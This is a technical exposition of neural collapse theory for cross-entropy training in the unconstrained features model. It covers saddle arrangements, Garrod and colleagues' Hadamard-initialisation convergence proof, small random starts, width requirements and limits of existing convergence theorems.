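The class 1 example has logits 2, −2, 0 and 0, so the model labels it correctly with a margin of 2. The squared entries of W and H sum to 16, so the normalised margin is 2/16, which is 75% of the 1/6 reached at collapse.

The KKT condition can be checked after dividing W and H by √2, which makes the margin exactly 1. For class 1, the constraints against classes 3 and 4 bind because both gaps equal 1. The constraint against class 2 is slack, with a gap of 2, so its multiplier is zero. Each binding constraint has multiplier 1/2. The condition for h₁ is then h₁ = ½(w₁ − w₃) + ½(w₁ − w₄), and the right-hand side is w₁ because w₃ and w₄ cancel. The other conditions follow in the same way.

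Gradient flow that starts exactly here only makes the weights longer. Let p_near be the probability on each of the two neighbouring classes and p_opp the probability on the opposite class. The pushes on w₁ from examples 3 and 4 cancel, and what remains points along w₁ itself:

dw₁/dt = 2(p_near + p_opp)w₁.

The same holds for every other weight vector and feature. The total loss falls below log 2 once the margin passes 2.4, so the path satisfies every condition of Theorem 3.2 but never collapses.

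Loss and accuracy would hardly distinguish the paired path from the collapsed path, so telling them apart requires measuring the geometry. Both paths have perfect accuracy and a loss that falls towards zero like 1/(t log t). On the paired path, the margin m satisfies dm/dt = 4(p_near + p_opp)m, which is close to 4m·exp(−m) at late times. On the collapsed path, the rate is close to 8m·exp(−m). After 3.2 million units of time, the collapsed path has a margin of 20 and a total loss of about 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, while the paired path has a margin of 19.3 and a loss of about 3.4 × 10⁻⁸. In the limit, the two losses differ by a factor of 4/3.

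### A way down from every other arrangement

Ji and colleagues' landscape theorem shows that at the paired arrangement, and everywhere else except collapse with ‖W‖ = ‖H‖, some direction at right angles to (W, H) lowers the loss, so none of these points is a local optimum. Without the restriction to right angles the statement would be trivial, because lengthening the weights always lowers the loss once the margins are positive.

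If the gradient has any component at right angles to (W, H), moving against that component lowers the loss. Otherwise the gradient points along (W, H), as in the paired arrangement, so EHᵀ = λW and WᵀE = λH for some number λ. These are the equations for a critical point of the penalised loss with penalty strength λ, so the argument for penalised training also applies here. It gives a descent direction whenever the largest singular value of E exceeds λ, and it again needs at least K feature dimensions.

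In the paired arrangement, λ is 2(p_near + p_opp) and the largest singular value of E is 4p_near. The singular value is larger than λ because the opposite class has the lowest logit and so gets less probability than the neighbours. The escape direction is the tilt that raises one pair and lowers the other.

### Are the saddles avoided?

Like Zhu and colleagues for the penalised loss, Ji and colleagues conclude from this landscape that training avoids the saddles and finds only collapse. In their appendix, they write more carefully that plain gradient flow may get stuck, as in the paired example, and that a guarantee would need randomness in training, such as the noise of SGD.

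Neither the noise nor a random start closes the gap by itself. The general theorems that Ji and colleagues cite are about points where the gradient is zero. In the unconstrained features model, all such points satisfy WᵀE = 0, which holds only if all the rows of W are equal, and then all the logits tie and the model guesses uniformly. The KKT saddles are not among them. Along the paired path the gradient is never zero, and the weights never approach any finite point. The KKT saddles are saddles only among weights of a fixed total size, whereas gradient flow keeps increasing the size, and the loss around the saddle becomes flatter as it does so.

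*Towards Understanding Gradient Flow Dynamics of Homogeneous Neural Networks Beyond the Origin* (2025) faces the same difficulty at the start of training. It follows homogeneous networks from very small weights to the first saddle they reach. Under the logistic loss, that saddle may lie at infinity, meaning that the norm diverges while the direction converges. The paper leaves the dynamics after such a saddle to future research.

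Training from some starting points certainly stays in a subspace too small for collapse. Suppose that no weight vector or feature initially has a component along some direction a in feature space, so that Wa = 0 and Hᵀa = 0. Then d(Wa)/dt = EHᵀa = 0 and d(Hᵀa)/dt = EᵀWa = 0, so both stay zero throughout training. A simplex ETF for four classes needs three dimensions and the paired arrangement uses only two, so training can never turn it into a tetrahedron. Garrod and colleagues found the same obstruction for the structured starts they analysed, where a singular value of the logit matrix that begins at zero remains zero.

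Random starts use every available direction, so they avoid this trap. They may still pass close to a saddle, and then it matters how fast they move away. Near an ordinary saddle at a finite point, a small deviation grows exponentially in time. For a slightly tilted cross, the growth is far slower. Let r be the size of the weights in the plane of the cross and δ the size of their components along the tilt. The two numbers λ and 4p_near are the growth rates:

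d(log r)/dt = 2(p_near + p_opp), d(log δ)/dt = 4p_near.

At large margins p_opp is negligible, so δ grows in proportion to r². The tilt of the arms is proportional to δ/r, so it grows only in proportion to r. While the tilt is small, r is proportional to the square root of the margin, which grows like log t.

If the arms of a cross tilt by z = 0.1 when the margin is 5, the tilt grows to about 0.2 by the time the margin reaches 20, after about six million units of time. Over the same period, the normalised margin rises from 76% to 78% of its maximum. The arms form a regular tetrahedron, which has z² = 1/2, only when the margin is close to 500, and that takes more than 10²⁰⁰ units of time. The saddle repels the path, as the landscape theorem suggests, but no training run could last long enough to reach the tetrahedron.

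Typical runs seem to avoid such regions. Ji and colleagues simulated the model with five classes and 20 feature dimensions for 100,000 steps of gradient descent. All their measures of distance from collapse fell steadily, at a rate of roughly 1/log t.

A simulation doesn't replace the missing proof, though. For balanced classes, at least K feature dimensions, no penalty, and W and H drawn at random, the theorems above don't prove that the total loss falls below log 2 from almost every start. They also don't prove that, once it has, the direction of the weights converges to collapse rather than to a saddle at infinity, and they don't bound how long a path may spend near a saddle. When Garrod and colleagues reviewed the model in May 2026, they listed the KKT result of Ji and colleagues and, beyond it, only their own proof of convergence for one special family of starting weights.

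## A complete trajectory proved for one family of starts

Garrod and colleagues chose starting weights for which training changes only K − 1 numbers, so they could follow the path of the unconstrained features model from the start of training to the limit of infinite time. The method comes from work on squared loss, where researchers have solved such paths exactly since 2013. Until 2025, the softmax prevented them from doing the same for cross-entropy.

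### Squared loss gives each mode its own equation

The singular value decomposition splits the logit matrix WH into modes. Each mode pairs a pattern across the rows (classes) with a pattern across the columns (examples), and its singular value gives its size.

Under squared loss, gradient flow on the model becomes

dW/dt = (Y − WH)Hᵀ, dH/dt = Wᵀ(Y − WH).

The only change from cross-entropy is that the logits WH replace the probabilities P. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved these equations for two-layer linear networks that start with the modes of WH already matching those of Y. The error Y − WH then has the same modes too, so each update changes their sizes and leaves their patterns alone. If mode i has size αᵢ in W, βᵢ in H and sᵢ in Y, its size in the logits is aᵢ = αᵢβᵢ, and

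dαᵢ/dt = (sᵢ − aᵢ)βᵢ, dβᵢ/dt = (sᵢ − aᵢ)αᵢ.

No other mode appears in these equations. The difference αᵢ² − βᵢ² stays constant, which is the conservation law behind balancedness applied to a single mode. When αᵢ = βᵢ, the two equations combine into daᵢ/dt = 2aᵢ(sᵢ − aᵢ), whose solution is a sigmoid curve:

a(t) = s·exp(2st) / (exp(2st) − 1 + s/a(0)).

A mode that starts at 10⁻⁶ with a target of 1 reaches half its final size after 6.9 units of time, while one with a target of 2 takes about 3.6 units. The learning time is roughly proportional to 1/s, where s is the target, so a network learns its strongest modes first.

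With one example per class, Y is the identity matrix and every mode's target is 1, so all the modes end at the same size and WH ends equal to Y. The K class features are then perpendicular and equally long, which satisfies NC2 after centring. So for aligned, balanced starts, the full trajectory under squared loss is known, and it ends in collapse.

Aligned starts are rare, but they approximate small random starts well under squared loss. Saxe and colleagues simulated a linear network and a tanh network from small random weights, and the sigmoid curves matched both reasonably well. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) gives a reason for this match in very large linear networks with tiny random starting weights. Their modes line up with the target while the loss is still at its initial value, and after that the loss comes entirely from modes the network has not yet learned.

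Han, Papyan and Donoho (2021), in *Neural Collapse Under MSE Loss*, used squared loss to stay closer to real networks. They trained three kinds of network on five image datasets and divided the loss into two parts. One part would remain even if the last layer were the best least-squares classifier for the current features, and the other comes from the last layer's deviation from that classifier. The deviation became negligible early in training, so they analysed what they call the central path, on which the last layer is always the least-squares optimum and only the features need an equation of motion.

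On this path, they also rescale the features continually so that the scatter within classes stays the same in every direction. The class means, measured in units of that scatter, form a matrix with K − 1 nonzero singular values ωⱼ. Each one obeys

c₁ log ωⱼ + c₂ωⱼ² + c₃ωⱼ⁴ = t + constant,

with the same c₁, c₂ and c₃ for every j. All the ωⱼ grow like the fourth root of t, so the scatter becomes negligible next to the distance between classes (NC1). Only the constants differ between modes, so the ratio of any two ωⱼ tends to 1, which gives NC2. However, ordinary gradient descent doesn't rescale the features in this way, and t = 0 is the moment when the network joins the central path. The result therefore leaves out the early phase of training.

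### Why the softmax mixes the modes

Under cross-entropy, the error is Y − P. The argument of Saxe and colleagues would still work if P had the same modes as WH and Y, but P generally doesn't, because the softmax exponentiates each logit and then divides each column by its own sum.

Three classes with one example each are enough to show the problem. Suppose the logit matrix WH has a single mode of size 1 with the pattern (2, −1, −1)/√6. This matrix is symmetric, so class 2's logit on the class 1 example and class 1's logit on the class 2 example are both −1/3. After the softmax, the two probabilities are 0.21 and 0.23, because the exponentiated logits in the two columns have different sums. The probability matrix P is therefore not symmetric, so it can't have the modes of WH, and the patterns in W and H start to change immediately.

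Many theorists avoid the problem by using squared loss. *The Accuracy Well* (2026), which tracks the classification accuracy of linear networks during training, uses it because it is easier to analyze, but notes that cross-entropy is more common in classification.

### A basis that survives the softmax

Garrod and colleagues found modes that the softmax preserves. They come from the Sylvester–Hadamard matrices, square tables of +1s and −1s whose sizes are powers of two. The smallest is the single entry 1, and each larger matrix has the previous matrix Φ in three of its quarters and −Φ in the lower right. For K = 4 the rows are (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, −1), (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1). Any two different rows are perpendicular, and the entry-by-entry product of any two rows is also a row of the table.

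Each column after the first splits the classes into two halves. For four classes, the splits are {1, 3} against {2, 4}, {1, 2} against {3, 4}, and {1, 4} against {2, 3}. A mode with one of these patterns raises the logits of the half containing an example's own class and lowers the others. The first column adds the same amount to every logit, so it has no effect on the loss and its mode never changes.

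Suppose the logit matrix is made of these modes. The logit of class j on an example of class k is then

(1/K) Σᵢ aᵢΦⱼᵢΦₖᵢ.

The products ΦⱼᵢΦₖᵢ again form a row of the table, so the matrix contains only K different numbers. For K = 4, with numbers p, q, r and s, its rows are (p, q, r, s), (q, p, s, r), (r, s, p, q) and (s, r, q, p). Every column holds the same four numbers in a different order, so all the columns have the same softmax denominator. The probabilities therefore have the same layout, with four new numbers in place of p, q, r and s.

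Any matrix with this layout has the columns of Φ as its modes. Multiplying it by (1, −1, 1, −1), for example, gives p − q + r − s times the same vector. So Y, WH, P and the error Y − P all have the same modes. The paper's name for starting weights with this structure is Hadamard initialisation. The softmax would not preserve most other choices of modes.

### The reduced equation

A Hadamard start has the form W = U·D_W·Rᵀ and H = R·D_H·Uᵀ for one example per class. Here U is Φ/√K, R is any rotation of feature space, and the diagonal matrices D_W and D_H hold the sizes αᵢ and βᵢ. For several examples per class, the formula for H repeats each class's feature vector. As with squared loss, αᵢ² − βᵢ² never changes, and Garrod and colleagues take αᵢ = βᵢ. After absorbing constants into the units of a and t, they arrive at

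daᵢ/dt = aᵢbᵢ/D,

where

bᵢ = Σⱼ Ψᵢⱼ exp(−xⱼ), D = 1 + Σⱼ exp(−xⱼ), xⱼ = Σᵢ Ψⱼᵢaᵢ.

The index i runs over the K − 1 modes that can change, and j over the K − 1 wrong classes. Ψᵢⱼ is 2 if mode i separates wrong class j from the correct class, and 0 otherwise. In these units, xⱼ is the gap between the correct logit and the logit of wrong class j. Every example has the same set of gaps, and the smallest is the margin.

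The model assigns wrong class j probability pⱼ = exp(−xⱼ)/D. The relative growth rate of mode i, bᵢ/D, is therefore twice the total probability on the wrong classes that mode i separates from the correct one. With one example per class, one unit of gradient-flow time equals two units of the rescaled time.

A mode that starts with positive size keeps growing, and a mode that starts at zero stays at zero. The total size of the modes goes to infinity. If all K − 1 modes have equal size, WH is a multiple of the matrix S = I − (1/K)·(all-ones matrix), which is the collapsed arrangement. The family also includes the flat cross, which has four classes, two modes of equal size and a third mode at zero.

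The geometry depends only on each mode's share of the total, âᵢ = aᵢ/Σₖaₖ. A share grows when its mode's growth rate is above the share-weighted average. This is the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory, in which a strategy spreads if its payoff is above average. When all K − 1 modes are present, the shares stay fixed only if they are equal.

### One step with four classes

When the sizes are a = (0.1, 0.2, 0.3), an example of class 1 has a gap of 2(a₁ + a₃) = 0.8 to class 2, 2(a₂ + a₃) = 1.0 to class 3 and 2(a₁ + a₂) = 0.6 to class 4. The model assigns these classes probabilities of 0.190, 0.155 and 0.232, and assigns 0.423 to the correct class.

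| Mode | Size | Wrong classes it separates from class 1 | Probability on those classes | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 2 and 4 | 0.422 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 3 and 4 | 0.387 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 2 and 3 | 0.345 | 0.69 |

The smallest mode has the highest growth rate because it separates the correct class from the two most probable wrong classes. After 0.1 units of time, the modes' shares have changed from 16.7%, 33.3% and 50.0% to about 16.8%, 33.4% and 49.8%. The largest mode still gains the most in absolute terms, since each mode grows in proportion to its size.

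With four classes, the smaller of any two modes always grows faster. Mode 1's growth rate minus mode 2's is 2(p₂ − p₃), where p₂ and p₃ are the probabilities on classes 2 and 3. The gap to class 2 minus the gap to class 3 is 2(a₁ − a₂). So if mode 1 is smaller than mode 2, class 2 has a smaller gap and a higher probability than class 3, which makes mode 1 grow faster. The same reasoning applies to the other pairs.

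### A distance to collapse that always falls

For larger K, the smaller of two modes doesn't always grow faster, so Garrod and colleagues needed a quantity that takes all the modes into account. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from equal shares to the actual shares, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it simplifies to

KL = log(ordinary average of the aᵢ / geometric mean of the aᵢ).

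It is zero exactly when all the modes have equal size, and it goes to infinity if any mode's share goes to zero. For a = (0.1, 0.2, 0.3) it is 0.096. The proof that it always falls has four steps.

1. The logarithm of the ordinary average grows at the average growth rate weighted by the shares. The logarithm of the geometric mean grows at the plain average growth rate. The rate of change of KL is the weighted average minus the plain average. In the example this is 0.744 − 0.770 = −0.026.
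2. Each wrong class is separated from the correct one by exactly K/2 modes. The growth rates therefore add up to K Σpⱼ, and the gaps add up to K Σaᵢ. The weighted sum Σaᵢbᵢ/D equals Σxⱼpⱼ.
3. Substituting these sums shows that the rate of change of KL has the same sign as the average of xⱼpⱼ minus the average of xⱼ times the average of pⱼ.
4. A wrong class with a larger gap has a smaller probability. Chebyshev's sum inequality states that when one list of numbers rises as the other falls, the average of their products is at most the product of their averages. So KL never rises. It stands still only when all the gaps are equal, which requires all the modes to have equal size.

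A quantity that decreases monotonically like this is called a Lyapunov function. Garrod and colleagues infer directly from this decrease that KL tends to zero. The inference needs one more step, because a decreasing quantity can level off above zero, and here the decrease slows exponentially as the gaps grow.

The step can be supplied by measuring the fall against T = log Σaᵢ, which goes to infinity, rather than against time. Dividing the two rates gives

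dKL/dT = 1 − (average gap)/(average gap weighted by the wrong-class probabilities).

As the modes grow, nearly all of the wrong-class probability sits on the smallest gaps, so the ratio of the weighted average gap to the smallest gap approaches 1. KL tends to zero, because if it levelled off above zero, the average gap would stay larger than the smallest by some fixed percentage. KL would then fall by at least a fixed amount for each unit of T until it became negative, which is impossible.

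The theorem puts no condition on the loss, so it applies from the start of training, when the modes may be tiny and the model close to guessing. The KKT theorem of Ji and colleagues applies only once the total loss is below log 2. For this family of starts, the proof shows that training fits the data, that the direction of the logits converges, and that the limit is collapse rather than a saddle.

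### Other distances can rise on the way

Experimenters usually measure the distance to collapse in a different way. In terms of the shares, a typical measure is

M = ½ Σ(âᵢ − 1/(K − 1))²,

half the squared distance from equal shares. Garrod and colleagues proved that M always falls for K = 2 and K = 4. For every larger power of two, there are starts from which it rises for a while.

Their illustration has eight classes and starts at (1, 1, 1, 1, 0.001, 0.001, 0.001). The four large modes separate six of the wrong classes from the correct one by gaps of about 4 or 6. Only mode 4 separates the seventh, with a gap of about 2, so most of the wrong-class probability is on that class. Mode 4 grows at a rate of about 0.24 and modes 1 to 3 at about 0.07, so the four large modes do not stay equal.

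The four large modes approach the proportions 1:1:1:2 while the small ones are still close to zero. This is the widest-margin arrangement the four can form alone. For a fixed total size, its smallest gap is 0.8 times that total, compared with 0.5 for four equal modes and about 1.14 for collapse. M increases from about 0.054 towards 0.069 along the way. KL falls throughout because the three small modes have the highest growth rate, about 0.29. This growth barely affects M because their shares remain tiny.

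Adding modes of size zero extends an eight-class example to 16, 32 or more classes. M also rises in these larger examples, and it still rises if the zeros are replaced by tiny positive numbers.

Other measures can rise at other values of K. The KL divergence with its two arguments swapped can rise at K = 8. The logarithm of the ratio between the largest and smallest modes always falls up to K = 8, but can rise at K = 16. A temporary rise in a collapse measure therefore doesn't show that a run will end somewhere other than neural collapse. Once M is small enough, it can only fall, although the threshold Garrod and colleagues proved becomes stricter as the modes grow.

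The rises in M come from factoring the logits as WH. If gradient flow acts directly on the logits instead, the equation becomes daᵢ/dt = bᵢ/D, without the factor aᵢ. Garrod and colleagues proved that M then always falls. A mode's growth rate is no longer proportional to its size, so being small doesn't slow a mode's growth while the larger modes change.

### How long a lagging mode takes to catch up

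Because the factor aᵢ keeps small modes small, a path can stay near a saddle for an extremely long time. One example has four classes and mode sizes (x, δ, x), with δ much smaller than x. This is the slightly tilted flat cross again, where δ is now the size of the tilt's mode in the logits. Its margin is about 2x. As before, the lagging mode grows at about twice the relative rate of the others, so δ grows roughly as x².

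x obeys dx/dt = 2x/(exp(2x) + 1), so the time needed to reach a given x grows exponentially in x. A path that starts at x = 1 with δ = 10⁻⁶ reaches x = 10, a margin of 20, after about 13 million rescaled units of time. By then δ is only about 10⁻⁴, a hundred-thousandth of x. At x = 20 the time is about 3 × 10¹⁵ and δ is still below 0.001. The lagging mode catches up only when x is around a million, at a time with more than 860,000 digits.

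Under squared loss, the same mode would catch up quickly. The large modes stop growing at their targets, and by the sigmoid formula a mode grows from 10⁻⁶ to 99% of its target in about 9 units of time. Under cross-entropy the targets are infinite, and as the large modes keep growing, the error signal that drives the lagging mode's growth shrinks toward zero.

The eight-class start above has the same problem. Near the proportions 1 : 1 : 1 : 2, the three small modes again grow at twice the rate of the large ones, so they catch up only after the large modes have grown roughly a thousandfold. Garrod and colleagues found that ordinary gradient flow from this start had not reached equal shares after a million units of time. To see the end of the path, they divided the gradient by its length at every step, which removes the slowdown. M then rose to a peak and fell towards zero. They have not proved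 that this accelerated flow always has the same limit as the ordinary one in this model.

A lopsided start stays lopsided even when it is close to zero. When all the gaps are small, every wrong class has a probability of about 1/K, so all the modes grow at a rate of about 1 and their ratios barely change. With four classes, a start at (10⁻⁴, 10⁻¹⁰, 10⁻⁴) arrives near (1, 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, 1), which is again a saddle that no feasible run would leave. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the ratios between the modes in the starting weights. Garrod and colleagues also proved that small Gaussian starts in very wide networks enter this stage with nearly equal modes.

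Small differences between modes also fade slowly when there are many classes. Expanding the reduced equation around equal sizes shows that, as the margin grows from near zero to m, the relative difference between two modes is multiplied by exp(−m/K). At a margin of 20, this leaves 0.7% of the initial difference for four classes, 29% for 16 classes and 98% for 1,024 classes. With a thousand classes, this model would come close to perfect collapse in a usable time only if the modes started out almost equal.

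### Simulations from random starts

Garrod and colleagues compared Hadamard starts with random ones in the unconstrained features model. The model had four classes, one example per class and four feature dimensions. They trained it by gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 and averaged ten runs. The random starts had Gaussian entries multiplied by about 0.001. Each Hadamard start had the same singular values as its random partner, so the two differed only in the patterns of their modes.

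The runs from Hadamard starts followed the reduced equation exactly, and the logit matrix stayed entirely within the Hadamard modes. In both groups, the loss stayed flat for about the first 1,000 steps. During this period, the modes in the runs from random starts turned towards the simplex ETF directions. Then the modes grew sharply, the loss dropped, and the three shares drifted slowly towards 1/3.

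The random runs didn't follow the theorem in every respect. Their KL divergence oscillated while the modes were turning, although M fell throughout. KL depends only on the sizes of the modes, so it doesn't reflect improvements in their patterns. Garrod and colleagues constructed a case where M rises, and they attribute its absence here to random starts not having such uneven mode sizes.

The agreement weakened as the number of classes grew. With eight classes, the shares in the two groups matched less closely even after the modes had turned, and convergence was much slower in both groups. With 16 classes, the Hadamard start was a noticeably worse approximation to the random one. Such approximations are usually very accurate under squared loss, so aligned starts provide weaker evidence for cross-entropy than for squared loss.

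### Where the proof applies

The theorem covers a set of starting weights that a random start has probability zero of belonging to, and the proof doesn't extend to starts near that set. The number of classes must also be a power of two, because Sylvester–Hadamard matrices exist only for those sizes. Garrod and colleagues regard this as a modelling choice, since it still allows many class counts besides two.

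Every mode must also start with positive size. This excludes modes at zero and modes in which αᵢ and βᵢ start with equal magnitude but opposite signs. An opposite-sign mode pushes the logits the wrong way, and training shrinks it towards zero but never makes it positive.

All the examples in a class begin with identical features, so NC1 holds throughout training. With αᵢ = βᵢ, the rows of W also line up with the class features throughout, so NC3 holds too. The only part of collapse that the theorem shows developing during training is NC2, in which the K − 1 modes become equal.

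The model has free features, no biases and no weight decay, and it is trained by gradient flow. The proof doesn't show that a real network would keep its modes in the Hadamard pattern. Even in the linear model, the result depends on having only two layers. Garrod and colleagues later found that with more layers, the KL divergence to collapse can grow without bound.

The first version of the paper describes collapse as "the inevitable outcome of gradient-based optimization in this setting", which is too strong for a theorem about Hadamard starts. In the abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Garrod and colleagues claim convergence only "under spectral CE training", meaning cross-entropy training from aligned starts, and describe the match with small random starts as qualitative.

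A follow-up at the same conference, *How Cross-Entropy Learns Data Modes*, loosens the requirement of balanced classes by allowing two groups of classes with different numbers of examples. It adapts the Hadamard modes to the imbalance so that the softmax keeps the logit matrix almost diagonal, apart from one extra mode. For suitably aligned starts, gradient flow then learns the modes one after another, as it does under squared loss. But the mode sizes still go to infinity, and only the normalised logits converge.

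## Random starting weights, near zero and larger

In practice, training starts from random weights, which the Hadamard theorem doesn't cover. If the weights are small enough, the softmax outputs are almost uniform at first, so the early part of the path can still be solved. If the weights are large, the features hardly change while the network fits its data, so they don't collapse within a practical training time.

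### Growth from near zero

Take the unconstrained features model with K classes and one example in each, and multiply random W and H by a tiny factor ε. Every logit is then of order ε², so each class gets a probability very close to 1/K. The error matrix Y − P is almost constant and equals S, the identity matrix minus 1/K in every entry. The flow equations become linear:

dW/dt = SHᵀ, dHᵀ/dt = SW.

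S already has the simplex ETF shape, and here it comes from the labels alone, as the one-hot answers minus a uniform guess. Adding and subtracting the two equations separates them:

d(W + Hᵀ)/dt = S(W + Hᵀ), d(W − Hᵀ)/dt = −S(W − Hᵀ).

Multiplying by S subtracts the average row from every row, so the average rows of W and Hᵀ stay constant. In what remains after subtracting those averages, W + Hᵀ grows like e^t while W − Hᵀ shrinks like e^(−t). W and Hᵀ therefore become nearly equal, which is NC3.

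Garrod and colleagues used this in their Theorem 8. Their starts have independent Gaussian entries multiplied by ε/√d, where d is the feature dimension. The sum of two independent Gaussians is also Gaussian, so W + Hᵀ starts as ε√(2/d) times a K × d matrix X of standard Gaussian entries. Keeping only the growing part gives

WH ≈ ½ε²e^(2t) · S(XXᵀ/d)S.

Each entry of XXᵀ/d is an average of d products of Gaussian numbers. As d grows, the diagonal entries approach 1 and the others approach 0, so the middle factor approaches the identity matrix. Since SS = S, the logits approach the simplex ETF shape.

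With n examples per class, the same growth happens √n times as fast. All examples in a class have nearly the same error, so their features move together and the differences between them stay of order ε. The class means grow, so the scatter within each class becomes small relative to the distance between classes, which is NC1.

### How much width the averaging needs

With K = 10 and d = 512, as in a ResNet on CIFAR10, the off-diagonal entries of XXᵀ/d typically differ from 0 by about 0.04, and the diagonal entries differ from 1 by about 0.06. The typical relative error of the whole logit matrix is √(K/d), or 14%. The nine modes, which would be equal at collapse, have relative sizes roughly between (1 − √(9/512))² ≈ 0.75 and (1 + √(9/512))² ≈ 1.28.

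Smaller starting weights don't reduce the spread, since the modes keep their ratios while the weights are near zero. Only greater width does, and an error of 1% would take 100,000 feature dimensions. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and 2,048 dimensions, the relative error is 70% and the modes range from about 0.09 to 2.9.

The next term in the expansion does push the modes toward equality. For Hadamard starts, Garrod and colleagues showed that small modes approximately obey daᵢ/dt = aᵢ(1 − aᵢ), so a larger mode grows slightly more slowly, relative to its size, than a smaller one. But the path soon leaves the range where this approximation holds. With eight classes, the factor exp(−m/K) found earlier implies that 8% of the initial difference would remain at a margin of 20.

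### Where the theorem stops

Theorem 8 describes the logits at time t* = log(1/ε)/(2√n). By then e^(2t√n) equals 1/ε, so the logits have grown from order ε² to order ε.

For ε = 0.001, ten classes, one example each and a very wide model, t* is about 3.5. At that point the model already labels every example correctly, but it gives the correct class a probability of only 0.100045, and the average loss is 2.3021, compared with 2.3026 for uniform guessing. The logits don't reach order one until about time 7, so the theorem covers roughly the first half of the time spent near zero.

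Extending the estimate to logits of a small fixed size, such as 0.01, should be routine, because the relative error of the linear equations is about as small as the logits. Beyond that point, three obstacles to proving collapse remain.

At any finite width, the path leaves the linear stage with unequal modes. Garrod and colleagues argue that collapse attracts nearby paths because, once the distance M is below their threshold, it can only fall. But they proved this only for Hadamard starts. With eight classes, the threshold is 1/512 while the modes are tiny, and it shrinks to about 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ at a margin of 10.

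Theorem 8 takes ε to zero, with t* growing as ε shrinks, and then takes d to infinity, but a proof of collapse has to fix ε and d and let time go to infinity. An error that is negligible at t* could still grow afterwards. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) deals with this in a simpler model with squared loss. It defines a limiting path by shrinking the starting weights, then proves separately that gradient flow started on that path converges. For cross-entropy in the unconstrained features model, that convergence proof is missing.

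**Drift of the singular vectors.** In an exact simplex ETF, all K − 1 modes have the same size, so any K − 1 perpendicular patterns whose entries each sum to zero describe it equally well. The width error makes the sizes unequal, which singles out one set of patterns at random. The softmax doesn't preserve these patterns, so they turn as the logits grow, and the proof that the KL divergence always falls no longer applies. The simulations of Garrod and colleagues don't isolate this drift, because their "residual energy" measures only how far the rows and columns of the logit matrix are from summing to zero, and it stays at zero however the patterns turn among themselves.

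Further simulations from random starts agree with the theorem about width. When Garrod and colleagues raised d from K to 5K for four classes, and to 10K for eight, the modes moved rapidly towards equal size while the loss was still flat. With d = K and an ordinary starting scale (ε = 1), the flat stretch shortened from about 1,000 steps to about 500 for four classes, and the mode sizes evened out about as well as before. But the residual energy was markedly higher, so the logits moved into the simplex ETF subspace much more slowly.

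As of December 2026, no theorem appears to cover training from random starting weights through the middle phase to the limit for cross-entropy with more than two classes.

### Fitting the data from a general start

Researchers know more about whether training fits the data at all. Zhang and Peyré (2026), in *Global Exponential Convergence of Two-Layer Linear Network Training*, proved that two-layer linear networks reach the lowest possible loss from a wide range of starts, with no need for tiny weights. Their theorem requires a smooth loss ℓ that satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality,

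‖∇ℓ‖² ≥ 2κ(ℓ − ℓ_min) for some fixed κ > 0,

where the gradient is taken with respect to the network's output matrix. The inequality prevents the gradient from becoming small while the loss is still above its minimum.

The proof relies on balancedness. The conserved difference WᵀW − HHᵀ gives lower bounds on the eigenvalues of WWᵀ and HᵀH that hold for all time. These eigenvalues control how fast the logits respond to an error. Zhang and Peyré call the sum of the two bounds the support gap g. If g is positive, the excess loss shrinks at least as fast as exp(−2κgt). Peyré (2026), in *Mean field conservation laws*, notes that finite steps generally break the conservation law slightly, but the preprint shows that sufficiently small steps still converge.

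The convergence theorem doesn't cover cross-entropy. A smooth loss that satisfies the PL inequality always attains its minimum, but cross-entropy only approaches zero as the weights grow. With two classes and a large margin m, the loss on an example is close to exp(−m) and its squared gradient is of order exp(−2m). The ratio of squared gradient to loss therefore falls towards zero as m grows, so no fixed κ > 0 satisfies the inequality.

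The theorem also doesn't cover convergence in direction, because its limits are finite weights. Reaching the minimum doesn't imply collapse either. Take squared loss with one example per class, and start with WH = 0 and with WWᵀ and HᵀH equal to the identity matrix. The flow ends at WH = Y, the exact labels, but the conservation law leaves each class's weight vector and feature with squared length √2. Their inner product is 1, so they end 45 degrees apart and NC3 fails. Starting with WWᵀ and HᵀH equal to a tenth of the identity reduces the final angle to about 6 degrees.

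Conserved quantities don't generally determine the endpoint either. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) finds a one-dimensional family of minima with the same conserved values in the case of two 2 × 2 weight matrices.

The conservation laws hold for cross-entropy, and they are enough to show that sufficiently wide models fit their data. Let N be the number of training examples, E = Y − P, and C = WᵀW − HHᵀ.

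1. C never changes. If d is at least N + K, a random Gaussian start gives C exactly K positive eigenvalues with probability one. Call the smallest of them c.
2. WᵀW equals C + HHᵀ, and adding HHᵀ cannot lower any eigenvalue. So all K eigenvalues of WWᵀ stay at or above c.
3. The loss falls at the rate ‖EHᵀ‖² + ‖WᵀE‖², which is at least c‖E‖².
4. Since the loss cannot go below zero, ‖E‖ must come arbitrarily close to zero at some times. At those times every correct class has a probability close to 1, so the loss is close to zero. The loss never rises, so it tends to zero.

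The total loss therefore falls below log 2, and the KKT theorem of Ji and colleagues applies from then on, saddles included. The argument bounds the time this takes only crudely, because c is of order ε² when the starting weights are small.

For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR10, the width condition requires d to be at least 50,010, about 100 times the feature dimension of a ResNet. A narrower model also works if the features start small enough relative to the classifier weights. With H = 0 and a random W, K dimensions are enough. The argument doesn't cover the earlier example in which two classes stay at zero forever, because C is zero there.

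Results for wide nonlinear networks have the same problem with infinite weights. *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* (2026) allows cross-entropy and proves that if gradient flow converges, its limit is a global minimum. But under unpenalised cross-entropy, the flow never converges on training data that the network can fit exactly, so the theorem does not determine the direction of the weights.

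### Large starts and the lazy regime

A network with large starting weights can change its outputs a lot while its weights change little relative to their size. Suppose the unconstrained features model has ten classes with ten examples each, and every feature and every row of W starts as a random vector of squared length 100. If d is very large, these vectors are almost perpendicular, so the starting logits are small compared with the vectors' lengths. To first order, W changes by AHᵀ and H by WᵀA, where A is the error Y − P added up over time. The logits are therefore about 200A.

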